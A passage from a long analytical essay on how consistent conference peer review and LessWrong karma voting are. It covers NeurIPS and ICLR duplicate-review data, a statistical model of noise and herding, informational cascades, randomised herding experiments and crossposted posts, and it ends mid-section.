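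Assuming three reviewers per paper, the difference in disagreement could be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.15), but assuming four, it is unlikely to be (*p* ≈ 0.008). Four is probably right, since the median paper in a public copy of the NeurIPS 2021 data had four reviews, although Huang doesn't know how the papers in that copy were selected.

Huang's second possible explanation for the gap is that area chairs sometimes make surprising decisions. In the simulation they never do, because a paper with a predicted chance of acceptance above 50% always gets in. If a paper with a 70% chance instead gets in 70% of the time, disagreement with four reviewers rises to 25.7%, which is consistent with the experiment. This could explain the decisions but not the scores, because area chairs' decisions don't change the reviewers' average scores, which were still too closely correlated in the simulation with four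 reviewers.

The check also can't rule out that reviewers are much noisier than the ICLR records imply, though it does rule out that they are much more consistent. When Huang set quality's share to 70%, the simulated committees disagreed on only 11.5% of papers, far below the real figure. But a share of 20% gave 25.6%, which is close to it.

Another test used only ICLR data. Huang took 18,740 papers with at least four reviews, randomly formed two pairs of reviewers for each, and applied the decision rule to each pair's scores. The pairs disagreed on 29.6% of the papers, and the model had predicted 29.4%. This close match is weak evidence because Huang had fitted the model to the same scores, and because both pairs belonged to the same committee and took part in the same discussion. As in 2014, the model described agreement within a committee well and overestimated agreement between committees.

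ICLR grew from 489 submissions in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025, so its records might show whether growth makes reviewing noisier. Disagreement between simulated two-member committees rose by 0.62 percentage points a year. Most of this rise seems to come from withdrawals. The data contain no withdrawn papers for 2017, but by 2025 authors were withdrawing a quarter of submissions, usually weak ones that both committees would have rejected. When Huang puts these papers back, the rise is only 0.21 points a year, which could easily be chance. Changes in the scoring scale also complicate the comparison, because converting the 2021 scores to the four-point scale alone lowered the estimate of quality's share from 38% to 35%.

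Huang finds no robust trend, which agrees with the comparison between the two NeurIPS experiments. As Huang says, the results are exploratory because the analysis plan came after the model had been fitted.

### Starting from the committees instead

Arbuzov and colleagues avoid the problem of agreement within committees by working backwards from the 2014 experiment. In their model, quality has a variance of 1 and every review adds fresh noise. They chose the amount of noise that would make the averages of two three-person committees correlate at 0.55:

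1 / (1 + 2.45/3) ≈ 0.55

A noise variance of 2.45 per review is about two and a half times what Cortes and Lawrence's variances imply, and means that quality accounts for only 29% of the variation in a single review. Huang's equivalent figure for NeurIPS 2021 is 26% if each committee had four reviewers, or 32% if it had three.

The 2.45 is not independent support for the 0.55, because it is the same measurement in different units. But the model does match two results it was not fitted to. Each of its committees accepts 50.5% of the papers another committee accepts, almost exactly as in the real experiments. When the committees choose spotlights and orals by average score alone, they share 24% of their choices, compared with about 25% for the same method in the 2021 data.

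The simulation also estimates how often three reviewers and a chair accept papers of different true rank, meaning rank in the readers' shared judgment, including their shared prejudices. They accept 74% of papers between the top 3% and the top 10% of submissions, and 51% of those between the top 10% and the top 25%, which also deserve a place. They accept 5% of papers from the bottom half, but there are so many of these that they make up about a tenth of the accepted list.

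### Reviewers in other fields

Machine-learning reviewers don't seem to be unusually inconsistent. To compare AI judges with humans, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, measured reviewer agreement on 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in computer science, physics, medicine and the social sciences. Two sets of reviewers put a pair of papers from the same conference in the same order 61.0% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

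Correlations are easier to compare with the other estimates. If scores follow bell curves and there are no ties, two reviews with a correlation of *r* put a pair of papers in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

and 61% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. This is a little above the 0.29 from NeurIPS in 2014. Since it pools all 46 conferences, it can't show whether some fields do better than others.

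*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of journal peer review, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation, which measures how well reviewers of the same manuscript agree, was also 0.34.

Grant reviewers may agree even less. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the US National Institutes of Health's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement about the applications' quality. But these applications were fairly strong, and it is harder to agree on a ranking when the candidates differ less.

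### Committees of language models

AI reviewers can look far more consistent than any of these people. *APRES* tested OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, all since replaced by newer models. The models reviewed papers from recent NeurIPS and ICLR conferences using more than 60 questions, which an automated search had selected for predicting citations. A model then ranked the papers using up to 20,000 pairwise comparisons.

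Models agreed well with their own earlier choices when rerun, and with other models from the same company. But some pairs of an OpenAI model and a Google model disagreed more often than they would have by choosing papers at random. The two models in such a pair can't both be good judges of which papers are best, even if each one chooses almost the same papers every time it is run.

A rerun keeps the model's biases, so it can't replace a second committee. To estimate noise as the NeurIPS experiments did, a test would need judges who differ from each other as much as two human reviewers do. Comparing different companies' models comes closer to this, and in those comparisons the advantage over human committees became unreliable.

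Papers that ranked higher in *APRES* were more likely to have been accepted by the real conferences, so the models' rankings are related to human judgments of quality. Bao and colleagues found much less agreement with people on a different task, judging research ideas. They had scientists rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers, then had other models rate the same hypotheses. One of the AI judges, o4-mini Deep Research, ordered pairs of hypotheses as the scientist did 41% to 55% of the time, depending on the criterion. The AI judges tended to give nearly every idea a similar, fairly good score, which would make them look consistent in a rerun. An open model, Qwen3-14B, did better after Bao and colleagues trained it on the scientists' ratings, matching biologists' preferences on 62% to 69% of pairs.

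## What theory predicts when many weak votes replace three careful reviews

A paper at NeurIPS gets three or four careful reviews, while a popular LessWrong post may get fifty votes, some from people who only skimmed it. Averaging reduces the effect of individual errors, so fifty poor judgments could be worth more than three good ones. But averaging helps less when the voters share the same biases or follow each other's votes.

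### One model for both filters

Suppose a filter scores each paper or post by averaging its judges' opinions, and that the average has four independent parts:

score = *Q* + *S* + *H* + *N*

*Q* is the real quality of the work. *S* is shared error, which a rerun would repeat. *H* is herding error, which would differ in a rerun. *N* is the individual noise that remains after averaging.

Let the variance in quality between posts be 1, so that the other variances are measured relative to it. Shared error has variance *s*, herding error has variance *h*, and each judge's individual noise has variance *v*. Averaging over *n* judges reduces *v* to *v*/*n* but leaves *s* and *h* unchanged.

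Two runs of the filter have the same *Q* and *S*, but *H* and *N* are new each time. The correlation between the two runs' scores is therefore

repeatability = (1 + *s*) / (1 + *s* + *h* + *v*/*n*)

and the correlation between the score and real quality is

accuracy = 1 / √(1 + *s* + *h* + *v*/*n*)

More herding lowers both numbers. More shared error lowers accuracy but raises repeatability, since judges with the same prejudice will agree with each other.

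### Three reviews against fifty votes

For the conference, we use *v* = 2.45, which Arbuzov and colleagues fitted to the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, and assume for now that reviewers have no shared error and don't herd. The forum values are illustrative guesses. Each voter is about four times as noisy as a reviewer (*v* = 10), and the voters' shared tastes vary between posts as much as quality does (*s* = 1). A single vote then has a correlation of 0.29 with quality, compared with 0.54 for a single review.

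| | Three reviews | Fifty votes | Fifty votes with herding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual noise, *v* | 2.45 | 10 | 10 |
| Shared error, *s* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Herding error, *h* | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Repeatability | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Correlation with quality | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Without herding, the fifty voters are far more repeatable than the reviewers but less accurate. Adding voters wouldn't close the accuracy gap, because even a million would only reach an accuracy of 0.71. With herding, the voters are much less accurate than the reviewers but still slightly more repeatable. A forum could therefore do better than NeurIPS in a duplicate experiment and still be worse at finding good work.

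The voters' individual carelessness has little to do with this. If they had no shared error and didn't herd, 13 of them would match the three reviewers' accuracy, and fifty would reach 0.91. Without herding, the fifty voters are more accurate than the reviewers as long as *s*, the size of the voters' shared error, is below about 0.62.

### Reviewers share errors too

The table is unfair to the voters, because it assumes that reviewers have no shared error, which the NeurIPS experiments could not have detected. For any value of *s*, some value of *v* produces the measured correlation of 0.55, and the reviewers' accuracy is then

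√(0.55 / (1 + *s*))

If reviewers had as much shared error as the imaginary voters (*s* = 1), their accuracy would be 0.52, and the fifty voters would be more accurate even with herding. The voters are more accurate once the reviewers' *s* exceeds about 0.21 without herding, or about 0.76 with it.

Arbuzov and colleagues simulated an error of this kind by assuming that reviewers respond to a paper's presentation as well as its quality, and that presentation had half the variance of quality. A second round of review then accepted 56% of the accepted papers again, up from 50%, while the chance of acceptance for papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% fell from 75% to 66%. Nobody knows how much presentation sways reviewers, so the simulation shows only the direction of the effect.

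The 0.55 also doesn't distinguish individual noise from an error that all the reviewers of one copy share but a second committee would not. The model represents this shared error by *h*, and discussion among reviewers could cause it. Arbuzov and colleagues show that *v* = 1 with *h* = 0.485 fits the measurement just as well as *v* = 2.45 with no *h*. With twelve reviewers per paper, repeatability would rise to 0.83 if all the noise is individual, but only to 0.64 if part of it is shared.

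### From a correlation to a flip rate

The NeurIPS experiments are best known for the share of accepted papers that a second committee rejected, so it helps to put correlations in the same terms. Suppose that the scores in both runs follow bell curves with a correlation of *r*, and that each run accepts the top share *a*. A paper is accepted if its score is more than *t* standard deviations above the average. For the top quarter, *t* is 0.674. The share of accepted papers that a second run would keep is then

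kept = *a* + (1 / 2π*a*) ∫ exp(−*t*² / (1 + sin *θ*)) d*θ*

with the integral running from 0 to arcsin *r*, and the flip rate is 1 − kept. The first term is what a lottery would keep, and the second is the gain from judges agreeing better than chance. For *r* = 0.55 and *a* = 0.25, the terms are 0.25 and 0.26, so a rerun keeps about 51% of the list. This is very close to what happened at NeurIPS.

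If the vote were repeated, the fifty voters would keep 78% of their top quarter without herding and 55% with it. The flip rate without herding would be 22% even though the scores from the two votes have a correlation of 0.91, because many posts score close to the cutoff.

The same formula converts a filter's accuracy into the share of the truly best quarter that it accepts. The three reviewers accept 63% of it, the fifty voters 58%, and the herding voters 51%. The gap between the reviewers and the voters without herding favours the reviewers and is smaller than the difference in their flip rates might suggest.

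At the same correlation of 0.55, a list of the top 3% would keep only 23% of its entries. But karma doesn't follow a bell curve, since a few posts collect far more than the rest. Anyone applying the formula to a forum should first convert karma totals to ranks and map the ranks onto a bell curve, because otherwise a handful of famous posts could dominate the correlation.

### Forty-five votes can count as eighteen

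The model gives each judge an equal say, but on LessWrong some votes weigh much more than others. Heavy votes make a score noisier because the heavy voters' quirks have less to cancel against. Survey statisticians face the same problem when some respondents have to stand in for more people than others. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, explain the usual measure, which comes from the statistician Leslie Kish:

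effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

A post might have 40 votes of weight 1 and 5 of weight 8, the strong vote of a user with at least 5,000 karma. The effective number of voters is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 80² / 360, or about 18. In the model without herding, replacing 45 equal votes with these unequal ones lowers repeatability from 0.90 to 0.78 and accuracy from 0.67 to 0.62.

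Kish's formula assumes that a voter's weight is unrelated to their opinion, and using it here also assumes that heavy voters are as noisy as everyone else. If the five heavy voters had a *v* below about 2.8 and the other forty had 10, the weighted score would be less noisy than an equal vote. That would require the heavy voters to be nearly as careful as NeurIPS reviewers, which seems possible for some researchers voting on posts in their own field but less likely for strong votes in general.

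Weighting votes can still make scores look more stable if the same heavily weighted voters take part in both runs. NeurIPS prevented this overlap by using different reviewers for each committee.

### Karma also counts readers

Conference scores are averages, so a fourth review doesn't raise a paper's score just by being there. Karma is a sum:

karma = number of readers × share who vote × average vote

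Suppose every vote has a weight of 1. A technical post on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, gets 200 readers. Forty of them vote, 36 up and 4 down, so the post ends with 32 karma. A post about a quarrel between two AI companies gets 2,000 readers, of whom 200 vote, 130 up and 70 down, so it ends with 60. The second post has almost twice the karma, although 90% of voters liked the first and only 65% liked the second.

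In the model, differences in readership can be either kind of error. A famous author or popular topic would attract a large audience on any rerun, so their effect belongs in *s* and makes karma look reliable. If a post gets few readers because of a big news story that day, or because one early downvote pushed it down the front page, the effect belongs in *h*.

Karma's dependence on readership is partly justified, since good posts get shared and a forum may reasonably want to reward work that helps many people a little. But a result that matters greatly to thirty specialists can't collect many votes, however good it is. Dividing karma by the number of votes would remove part of the problem, but would still leave out readers who didn't vote.

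### How a crowd can settle on the wrong answer

The model treats herding as a fixed amount of error but doesn't explain why it happens. One explanation is an informational cascade. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that even sensible people may ignore their own opinion after seeing what a few others did.

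Suppose half of all posts are good and half are bad, and each reader's private impression of a post is right 70% of the time. Readers vote up or down in turn, see all earlier votes, and want to vote correctly. The first two readers follow their own impressions. If the second reader's impression conflicts with the first vote, the evidence is evenly balanced, so they may as well trust themselves.

If the first two readers both vote up, the third knows of two favourable impressions. Even if their own impression is unfavourable, the two favourable ones outweigh it, so they vote up. Later readers therefore can't tell from that vote what the third reader thought. The fourth reader is in the same position as the third and also votes up, as does everyone after them.

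The first two readers are both right 49% of the time (0.7²) and both wrong 9% of the time (0.3²). In the remaining 42% of cases their votes cancel out, and the next two readers start again from nothing. So the crowd settles on the wrong answer with probability

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 16%

Almost 99% of crowds settle on a verdict by the tenth vote, and on average only three or four private impressions affect the result. A cascade of a thousand voters would be wrong about 16% of the time, the same as a majority of five people voting in secret. A majority of 45 people voting in secret would be wrong on about one post in 400. Two separate crowds, each in its own cascade, would reach opposite verdicts on 26% of posts, about half the rate expected from coin tosses.

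The 16% error depends on what people do when the evidence is balanced. In the 1992 paper they toss a coin, which makes the second vote less informative and raises the error to 25%. The review *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) points out that overconfidence can help. People who overrate their own judgment follow it instead of tossing a coin, so later voters learn more from their votes.

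A respected early voter can make things worse. If everyone knows that the first voter's judgment is even slightly better than their own, the second voter will defer to it, and so will all the others. The crowd then relies on one person and is wrong almost 30% of the time. The 2021 review mentions a precaution against this from the Talmud, in which the judges of the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority. On LessWrong, readers who see a score of 8 from a single vote can tell that an established user cast it.

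Cascades could also happen at conferences. Bikhchandani and his co-authors gave the example of a referee who hears that another journal has rejected a paper and leans towards rejecting it too. NeurIPS requires reviewers' first opinions to be private, and a forum could do the same by hiding scores at first. The LessWrong post *lesswrong shows you social signals before the comment* proposes hiding them for the first hour after a comment appears.

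### Where votes break the assumptions

In the cascade model everyone's impression is equally strong, but a reader who has found a fatal mistake in a proof won't be swayed by a score of 100. According to the 2021 review, if some people can have arbitrarily strong evidence, a crowd eventually reaches the right answer, though possibly very slowly. LessWrong's strong votes should also help, because they generally reveal more of what voters think.

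However, reading takes time, which works in the opposite direction. If forming a private impression takes even a little effort, and people care only about voting correctly, everyone after the first voter would copy that vote without reading the post. Few forum users behave this way, because they read posts for the content and don't have to vote. But someone who skims a long technical post and upvotes it because it already has a high score is doing something similar.

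Forum readers also see a total, whereas people in the basic model see every vote in order. Readers may therefore count the same evidence many times, treating 200 karma as 200 separate opinions when most voters had been looking at the score. A cascade in the basic model is fragile because everyone knows that it rests on a lead of two, so a little public evidence, such as one good critical comment, can reverse it. If readers double-count, their confidence grows with every vote, and a mistaken cascade becomes much harder to reverse.

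The total also omits people who read a post without voting. If voters see only upvotes and don't know how many people came before them, no cascade of rejection can start, because a low score might just mean that few people have read the post yet. But LessWrong shows a post's date, and a low score on a week-old post suggests that many people saw it and weren't impressed.

Voters who try to correct a total that looks too high don't follow the crowd either. *do you vote based on what you think total karma should be*, for example, gives a first-hand account of strongly downvoting a post that would have earned a mild upvote if its karma had been lower. This habit reduces herding error, but the order of votes still matters. A commenter in *karma votes blind to or accounting for score* imagines a mostly bad article on which 20 people want to vote down, 5 want to vote up, and 20 think the total should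 be exactly zero. If the first two groups voted their opinion and the third group stayed out, the article would end on −15 whatever the order.

With the third group voting, the result can be anything from −20 to +5, and it depends on who votes last, unlike in a cascade, where the first voters decide the outcome. Suppose the 20 critics vote first and bring the total to −20. The 20 people aiming for zero then bring it back to 0, and the 5 admirers raise it to +5. If the admirers vote first instead, the people aiming for zero only need to cancel 5 votes, and the critics then take the total down to −20.

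Finally, the cascade model assumes that new people keep arriving however earlier people voted. In the discussion under *lesswrong shows you social signals before the comment*, a user explains that LessWrong hides posts with a score of −5 by default, even from its page of all posts. This user often gives unfairly downvoted posts a strong upvote, then withdraws it once other people have voted them up. Without such votes, an unlucky post may never get the readers who could correct its score, while an overrated post keeps attracting people who might vote it down.

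## Randomised tests of herding among voters and reviewers

Herding among forum users is hard to detect from ordinary votes. Posts with a high early score may collect more upvotes because the score swayed later readers, or because the posts are good. An experimenter can separate these explanations by randomising what people see first. Researchers have tried this with comments on a news site, posts on Reddit, songs, a few LessWrong posts and papers at a machine-learning conference.

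### One random vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, cast random first votes on comments at a website where users share and discuss news stories. MIT News reports that the researchers could not name the site for legal reasons, that it works much like Reddit, and that the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments received an upvote, 1,942 a downvote, and the other 95,290 neither.

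The random upvote made the first person who saw the comment 32% more likely to upvote it. Later readers did not offset this by downvoting these comments more often, so the advantage grew. By the end, comments with the random upvote scored 25% higher on average than those left alone.

The random downvote had no lasting effect on the average score. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that some readers followed the downvote and others voted the comment back up, so the two reactions cancelled out.

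Some of the herding came from people changing their opinion of a comment, and some from more people voting. Users of the site tended to vote up rather than down, so higher turnout alone would raise a score. Turnout could raise karma in the same way.

The researchers detected herding in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in comments on economics, IT, general news or "fun". This may mean that people herd less on technical subjects, but with about 4,000 upvoted comments spread over seven subjects, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in some of them.

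The news site did not sort comments by score, so the random vote could change what readers thought of a comment but not how many saw it. *Meta*, a LessWrong post about the experiment, points out that the bias should be worse on sites that sort by score, such as LessWrong.

A later experiment on Reddit, which ranks posts by their votes, found a smaller effect. *Your (social media) votes matter* (Sieff, 2017) describes how Tim Weninger of the University of Notre Dame randomly gave each of 93,019 new posts an upvote, a downvote or no vote. The upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, and the downvote lowered it by 5%. The upvote also made a post about 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000.

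For comments on Reddit, the results were almost the reverse of those on the news site. A random downvote cut a comment's final score by 37%, while a random upvote had no detectable effect. Early votes mattered on both sites, but a third site might not react like either one.

### The same songs in separate markets

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, repeated each item's whole history several times, rather than only randomising its first vote. They built a website where people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. The site assigned each visitor at random to one of nine markets. In eight, visitors could see how many times earlier visitors to the same market had downloaded each song. In the ninth, they saw no counts.

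This experiment is the closest thing to a duplicate experiment on popularity. The researchers ran it twice, with 14,341 participants in all. Each market with counts had about 700 visitors. The market without counts had about 1,400, so the researchers could split it at random into two audiences of about 700 each.

The split shows how much two audiences differ when nobody can influence anybody else. That baseline matters because a song in the second experiment averaged only about 21 downloads in each market with counts, so its popularity would have varied somewhat even without influence.

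In both experiments, a song's share of downloads differed more between two markets that showed download counts than between two halves of the market that didn't (*p* < 0.01). The first experiment listed the songs in random order, and the second put the most downloaded at the top. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, report that the markets diverged about 50% more in the second experiment, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.06). In an extreme case from Salganik's book *Bit by Bit*, the song "Lockdown" came first in one market and 40th in another.

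Visible counts also made downloads more unequal. The Gini coefficient measures this inequality, from 0 if every song has the same number of downloads to nearly 1 if one song has them all. In the second experiment it was 0.19 in the market without counts and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the markets with them.

Quality still affected how well songs did. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the market without counts. They found that the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. The ranks of middling songs were the hardest to predict.

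The luck mostly cancelled out over several markets. The songs' average ranks across the eight markets of the first experiment correlated at 0.93 with their average ranks in the second. Visible counts therefore mainly added herding error rather than shared error. But a forum post has only one voting history, so its readers can't average out the luck.

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data and separated the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it. They found that people were more likely to listen to a song if the counts showed it was popular, but once they had heard it, the counts made no difference to whether they downloaded it.

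When the site sorted songs by popularity, visitors had almost a 50% chance of listening to the top song and about a 5% chance of listening to one in the middle. When the order was random, the chances were about 20% and 7%. The median visitor listened to only one song, so a song that got few early downloads had little chance to recover.

On the news site, an early vote changed how people voted on a comment in front of them, while in the music markets the counts mostly changed which songs people tried. A forum that hid karma to reduce herding could stop it from swaying readers' opinions, but the front page would still steer them towards posts that had done well early on.

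### A coin toss on LessWrong

LessWrong has had its own small randomised test, which used comments instead of votes. In February 2012, a user called Grognor noticed that the first comment under many of the site's top posts began with "upvoted". It was unclear whether these comments attracted votes or good posts were just more likely to receive them.

In *LW anchoring experiment*, the pseudonymous writer gwern set up a second account, Rhwawn, and gave it a history of ordinary comments. After publishing a post, gwern tossed a coin. On heads, Rhwawn commented "Upvoted" and added a stock reason, such as "just enough math". On tails, Rhwawn commented "Downvoted" and added a matching complaint, such as "not enough math". Rhwawn didn't actually vote on the post. Gwern recorded the post's karma 30 days later.

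Gwern also invited eight other frequent authors to do the same with their own posts, and shared Rhwawn's password with those who agreed. The experiment was meant to last a year, but gwern had lost interest by September 2012. It ended with 17 posts:

| Planted comment | Karma of each post | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Upvoted" | 10, 19, 20, 22, 49, 50, 62, 120 | 44 | 35.5 |
| "Downvoted" | 9, 11, 11, 16, 19, 20, 23, 33, 45 | 21 | 19 |

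If we pick one post at random from each row, the post with the "Upvoted" comment has the higher karma about 74% of the time. A rank test, which ignores how far apart the scores are, gives *p* = 0.11. The post with 120 karma was by Yvain, a well-known author on the site. Without it, the mean for "Upvoted" posts falls to 33 and the *p*-value rises to 0.20.

Gwern also ran a Poisson regression, which gave a tiny *p*-value even without Yvain's post, and took this as evidence of an effect. But that test treats every point of karma as an independent event. If that were right, the variance of karma within each group would be about the same as the mean. It was about 7 times the mean for "Downvoted" posts and 29 times for "Upvoted" ones, so the tiny *p*-value is very weak evidence of an effect.

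The results lean towards herding, but 17 posts are too few to establish it. With so few posts, random assignment can easily put the more popular authors in one group. If the true effect were 25%, as on the news site, and karma varied as much as it did here, an experiment would need nearly 300 posts to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Every post received one comment or the other, so we can't tell whether praise raised karma or criticism lowered it. A comment about voting might also remind people to vote, which would raise the karma of most posts whatever the comment said. The experimenters knew which comment they had planted, and this could have affected how they replied to readers.

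The "Downvoted" comments ended with an average of about −6 karma, and the "Upvoted" comments with about 0. LessWrong hid comments with very low scores, so some readers probably never saw the criticism.

Above all, gwern's experiment planted comments rather than changing scores. Readers can see a post's score before they start reading, while comments come after the text. In the chat that led to the experiment, one user admitted to sometimes wanting to upvote a post because others had, but said they usually decided how to vote before reading the comments. An experiment with real votes might therefore find a larger effect than gwern's.

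### Who speaks first among reviewers

Reviewers at most machine-learning conferences write their reviews before they see anyone else's, so herding can begin only in the discussion that follows. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the reviewer who opens that discussion has too much influence over the result.

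The trial covered 1,544 ICML 2020 papers that looked borderline and whose reviewers disagreed. For about half, the researchers asked the reviewer with the highest score to open the discussion, and later asked the reviewer with the lowest score to join in. For the rest, they reversed the order. Inviting both reviewers mattered because inviting only the more favourable one might have changed who took part as well as who spoke first. The reviewers and area chairs did not know about the trial.

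| | Highest scorer asked to open | Lowest scorer asked to open |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 755 | 789 |
| Discussions opened by the highest scorer | 53% | 9% |
| Discussions opened by the lowest scorer | 15% | 59% |
| Opener's average initial score, out of 6 | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Change in reviewers' average score | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Change in the spread of scores (standard deviation) | −0.23 | −0.21 |
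| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |

If reviewers tended to follow the opener, ICML should have accepted more of the papers whose highest scorer was asked to open the discussion. It accepted slightly fewer, and the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12). The 95% confidence interval allows for an advantage of at most one percentage point from asking the highest scorer to open. The requests changed who opened the discussion for only 44% of papers, so the advantage when the highest scorer actually opens could be about two points, but a large effect is very unlikely.

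The trial tested only one kind of herding. It compared the effects of assigning each of the two most extreme reviewers to speak first, whereas reviewers normally choose whether to do so. Stelmakh and colleagues mention a 1992 laboratory study by Suzanne Weisband in which people who chose to speak first influenced their group much more than people picked at random. Weisband's groups knew that the choice was random, and the ICML reviewers did not, but a forceful reviewer who volunteers to speak first might still have more influence than one asked to by email.

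Who takes part in the discussion at all may matter more. Only about 30% of reviewer assignments at NIPS 2016 led to a message in the discussion, and Shah and colleagues found that final decisions agreed more often with the reviewers who took part than with those who stayed silent. This finding is observational, so we can't tell whether speaking up gave these reviewers more influence or they were better informed to begin with.

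### Why reviewers' scores still converge

The ICML reviewers' scores moved closer together, although the reviewers did not follow whoever opened the discussion. The standard deviation of a paper's scores fell by about a fifth in both groups. Other studies have found similar convergence once reviewers can see each other's opinions.

*Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) compared 3,870 reviews from the 2018 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics before and after authors replied. Reviewers raised 245 scores, lowered 248 and left 3,377 (87%) unchanged. The best predictor of a change was the gap between a reviewer's score and the average of the other reviewers' scores. Reviewers who scored below that average tended to raise their scores, and those above it tended to lower them. The content and tone of the authors' reply added little to the prediction,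 but mattered somewhat more for borderline papers.

These findings are compatible with the ICML trial, because reviewers can adjust to each other without following a leader. Their scores then converge, while the average stays the same regardless of who opens the discussion. This is roughly what happened at ICML, where openers with low scores raised them by 0.20 on average and openers with high scores lowered them by 0.10. The other reviewers' changes offset these, so the overall average barely changed.

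Huang draws the same distinction between mutual adjustment and following the most vocal reviewer, and finds slight evidence of convergence in the ICLR records. In 2020, 24% of papers received the same score from all their reviewers, while the model, which treats reviewers as independent, predicted 19%.

The drop of a fifth at ICML is roughly the convergence needed to explain why the 2014 NeurIPS committees agreed less than their reviewers' scores suggested. But the ICML trial selected papers on which reviewers disagreed, which left more room for scores to converge, so the change across a whole conference is probably smaller.

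Gao and colleagues call the convergence "conformity bias" and suggest hiding reviewers' opinions from each other. I would not call it a bias on this evidence alone, since other reviewers' scores contain information. A reviewer who gave a paper 6 and learns that two competent reviewers gave it 3 has good reason to reconsider, and most reviewers don't change their score at all. But some may change it only to avoid an argument, and we can't tell from the scores how often this happens.

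Reviewers may leave their scores unchanged for reasons other than stubbornness. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) describes a randomised trial that tested whether reviewers cling to their first score and found no evidence that they do. But the scores varied more than the researchers had planned for, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) reports the fall of 9% to 10% in disagreement at ICLR, based on the 2024 and 2025 conferences. In 2025, reviewers raised 23% of scores and lowered only 1%, and the average rose from 4.78 to 5.15. Conformity alone would not explain such a one-sided change, so the authors' replies probably persuaded some reviewers. However, many of the increases came within an hour of the reviews' release, when authors had barely had time to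 reply.

These changes affected the ranking as well as the spread. Nearly a fifth of the papers in the top 30% before the authors' replies had dropped out of it afterwards. Some of that movement may be herding and some may be better judgment. Kargaran and colleagues could not separate the two because they had no comparison group of reviewers who were kept from seeing the other reviews.

They also report that disagreement fell by 41% to 48% for papers chosen as orals, but by 6% to 7% for rejected papers. They interpret this as evidence that reviewers influenced each other more on the best papers. But ICLR chose the orals after the scores had changed. A paper with three high scores and one low one is more likely to become an oral if the low score rises, so the orals would include many papers whose scores had converged even if reviewers influenced each other equally on all papers.

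Repeatability depends on whether discussion brings separate committees closer together. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a study of hospital care by Timothy Hofer and colleagues (2000) in which pairs of physicians reviewed the same cases. Discussion increased agreement within each pair but not between pairs. At the European Symposium on Algorithms in 2018, however, the two committees' rankings also became more alike during discussion, so greater agreement within one committee may or may not extend to another.

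### From news sites and music to an alignment forum

The ICML trial is a poor guide to forum voting because its reviewers committed to a score before they saw anyone else's, whereas forum readers see the karma before they vote. The news site, Reddit and the music markets are closer to forum voting in this respect, but they too differ from a forum of specialists.

LessWrong's front page probably directs people towards whatever did well early by chance, like the song list in the second music experiment. But a small forum publishes few enough posts on a specialised subject that regular readers can look at most of them. Salganik and Watts ran a third music experiment with 2,930 older and more international participants, who listened to about twice as many songs each. The markets diverged less, and the researchers suspect that this was because good songs were less likely to go unnoticed. Long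 technical posts take more time than songs, however, and readers may open many without reading far.

The music experiments deliberately used unknown bands, while a famous researcher's post will find readers even after a bad start, so chance has less effect on its reception. Readers with the expertise to check an argument themselves should also be less prone to herding. The lack of detectable herding in comments on IT and economics is only weak evidence for this, because commenting on IT news is very different from judging a new alignment method.

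But a single early vote can be much larger on LessWrong than in any of these experiments. A strong upvote from a user with 25,000 karma adds ten points, and nobody has tested how later voters react to a vote that large.

We can roughly estimate how much a single ordinary vote might matter. Suppose half of all posts got a lucky early upvote that raised their final karma by 25%, as on the news site, and the other half did not. In gwern's sample, where the top post had 13 times the karma of the bottom one, this luck would account for only about 2% of the variation in karma on a logarithmic scale.

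In the earlier example of fifty voters, herding error made up 31% of the variation in scores. To reach that level, each post would need about thirteen independent chance events, each with as much effect as the random first vote. Posts get many votes, but later votes change the total by a smaller proportion and probably sway readers less. The example may therefore exaggerate herding on LessWrong, unless strong votes and the front-page ranking give early luck much more influence than it had on the news site.

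## The same text judged by two audiences

The music experiments gave separate audiences the same songs, and something similar happens when an author crossposts a text to another forum. Reddit users also post the same links repeatedly, sometimes with very different results. Neither is a true duplicate experiment, because nobody assigned the readers at random.

### Crossposts on LessWrong and the EA Forum

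Kniejski (2025), in *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get based on EA karma*, collected 189 posts that authors had published on both sites with the crossposting tool between 6 March and 29 September 2025. Kniejski sorted them into six categories and, for each category, fitted a straight line that predicts a post's LessWrong karma from its EA Forum karma:

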